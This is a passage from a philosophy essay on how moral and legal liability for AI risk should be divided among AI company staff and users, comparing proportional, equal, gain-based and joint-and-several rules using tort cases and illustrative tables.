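Jubb doesn't think the liability of people in a coordinated organisation should depend on how much they contribute. He gives the example of an incompetent concentration camp guard whose mistakes leave the camp with fewer prisoners than it would have had without him. The guard's contribution to the harm is negative, but he is still liable because he took on the role and tried to carry it out. Jubb thinks a chief executive is responsible because of her power to direct the company, however she uses it.

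Proportional charges therefore suit rival AI companies and their customers better than they suit colleagues in one company. A subscriber can cancel easily and doesn't coordinate with other subscribers, so the rule fits her well, though she would owe almost nothing under it. A lead researcher should owe more than an office manager mainly because she has more say over what the company builds. Such power also comes in degrees, so Jubb's argument doesn't imply that all employees owe the same.

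### When other contributors do nothing

Suppose each of the company's 5,000 employees owes $20,000 a year to the common fund, but only 500 of them pay. To raise the same $100 million, each of the 500 would have to give $200,000 a year.

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, thinks that when some people don't do their part, it is unfair to demand more from those who do. On his view, each person need only give what she would have to give if everybody complied, so the 500 still owe $20,000 each. David Miller, in *Taking up the slack?*, also thinks requiring more would be unfair.

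*Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) replies that the people who need help shouldn't have to suffer for others' moral failings either, and that their suffering is far worse than paying a bit more. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, argues that we must make up for people who do nothing, but that these people wrong both those they fail to help and those they unfairly leave to pay in their place.

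Murphy's argument is about the duty to help others, which is only part of what an AI employee owes. Her debt for her own contribution to AI risk stays at $20,000 whatever her colleagues do, because she didn't make their contributions. If the fund is short and more money would protect people, she has a reason to give more, but so does a neighbour with the same income who has never worked on AI.

It is also harder to justify forcing her to pay the extra. Stemplowska discusses this question in relation to refugees in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*. Some think people who have done their fair share have only a humanitarian obligation to do more, which nobody may enforce. Stemplowska has defended the opposing view, that the extra duty can be enforceable under certain conditions. Even if she is right, anyone collecting money for the fund should pursue the 4,500 employees who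 have paid nothing before asking the others for more.

The problem doesn't arise for every duty. Nobody can resign on a colleague's behalf, so an engineer who leaves has done all she can to stop contributing. One person can often give all the warning that is needed, so the unfairness of having to do it alone is a poor reason to keep quiet.

### When one contributor can't pay

A similar problem arises in tort law when several people cause one injury and some of them are bankrupt or missing. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays must try to recover the rest from the others. Under proportionate liability, each pays only her own share, and the victim loses any share that can't be collected.

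In 1987 the Supreme Court of Florida considered the case of a woman whose fiancé had rammed her car on a ride at Walt Disney World. The jury had found her 14% at fault, her fiancé 85% and Disney 1%. The court upheld joint and several liability, so Disney had to pay 86% of her damages.

Britain's highest court took the other approach in *Barker v Corus* (2006). The workers in the case had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Many had breathed in asbestos at several firms, and nobody could tell which firm's dust was responsible. The judges made each employer pay only for its share of the risk, so victims were not fully compensated if the other firms no longer existed. Within three months Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma in the Compensation Act 2006.

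Parliament had a good reason for the rule, since when one wrongdoer doesn't pay, it's fairer for another wrongdoer to bear the loss than for the victim to. But the rule works best for defendants with insurance and lawyers, who can absorb the loss or pursue the others. It would suit five AI companies whose products had jointly caused a disaster. It would be a bad rule for an office manager, who could lose her house because the chief executive had moved his money abroad. She should owe her own share at most, and in practice victims would sue her employer.

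### Four people under each rule

Suppose a lead pretraining researcher adds 4,100 expected deaths, a safety evaluator 82, an office manager 8.2 and a paying user 0.082. The evaluator's figure is as high as the average employee's because her company mostly uses her tests to reassure customers. The researcher has gained $6 million from her job, the evaluator $1.5 million and the office manager $500,000. To compare the rules, suppose also that these four alone must pay $1 million to the victims of a smaller disaster, to which they contributed in the same ratios.

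| Rule | Lead researcher | Safety evaluator | Office manager | Paying user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to share | $978,450 | $19,570 | $1,960 | $20 |
| Proportional, above a threshold of 10 expected deaths | $980,400 | $19,600 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Same for everyone | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Proportional to gain | $750,000 | $187,500 | $62,500 | Nothing |
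| Joint and several | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |

Charging everyone the same is plainly wrong here, because a user who paid $240 for a subscription would owe $250,000. Charging by gain is more reasonable than it looks. The office manager pays 32 times as much as she would under the proportional rule, but she can pay with money she would not have without the company. The table has no row for knowledge because knowledge gives no sensible way to split a bill, though it matters for other duties.

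The next table applies the duties from earlier sections to the same four people, assuming that the company's work is not justified.

| Duty | Lead researcher | Safety evaluator | Office manager | Paying user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | Leave, or move to work that lowers the risk, even at a large loss of pay | Stay if managers act on her results; otherwise leave | Leave if she can easily find similar work | Cancel if she hardly uses it |
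| Refusing | Refuse to launch a run before its safety tests are finished | Refuse to approve a report she knows is misleading | Seldom has anything to refuse | Has no tasks to refuse |
| Warning | Tell the public how dangerous she thinks the work is | Report failed tests to her manager, then to a regulator if necessary | Report a hidden danger if she comes across one | Tell the company if the model does something dangerous |
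| Offsetting | Prevent 4,100 expected deaths, or as many as she can | Prevent 82 | Prevent 8.2, perhaps with a modest yearly donation | Match the subscription, or do nothing |
| Compensating | Give up most of what she gained | Give up part of her gains, and more if she hid a fault | Give up a small part of her gains | Pay through taxes or a levy on the company |

### Testing a simpler pattern

The table can't be reduced to the rules that remedial duties vary with a contributor's share, duties to warn vary with what the contributor knows, and the duty to stop is all or nothing, because there is a good counterexample to each.

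A researcher might resemble Jubb's incompetent guard. Suppose she joined the company eagerly and spent two years on a training method that turned out to be worse than the old one, which delayed the next model by a month. If the delay lowered the risk, she has nothing to offset. But if the company's work was wrong, she still took part in it and made a lot of money, and it would be odd if she alone owed nobody an apology or any of her gains. The duty to offset therefore seems to grow with one's share, because its purpose is to cancel added risk. The duty to compensate also depends on what she was trying to do, how careless she was and what she gained.

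The lead researcher has a stronger duty to warn the public about the general danger than a subscriber who has read Hubinger's estimate and everything Coxon wrote. The subscriber may know as much about that danger as many employees do, but she has little duty to warn because anyone can read the same articles. If the researcher repeats their claims, the public learns that somebody who builds the models believes them. The researcher's duty to give a general warning comes mostly from her credibility.

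Knowledge determines who must report a specific fault, but not how much that person must sacrifice. If an intern sees a failed test on an evaluator's screen, both should tell a manager. If the company hides the result, the evaluator may have to risk her job to correct the report that relies on her work, but the intern probably doesn't have to risk his.

The claim that stopping is all or nothing is the weakest of the three. It fits a task such as removing a safeguard, since an engineer who thinks the removal is wrong can't do her duty by working slowly. Most contributions are easier to reduce by degrees. A researcher who cuts her pretraining work from five days a week to one, and spends the other four testing models, removes most of what she was adding to the risk. Even where a person must either resign or stay, her reasons for resigning are stronger the larger her share and the more easily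 she could find other work. A lead researcher with three job offers has a much stronger duty to leave than an office manager whose family would lose their visas if she left.
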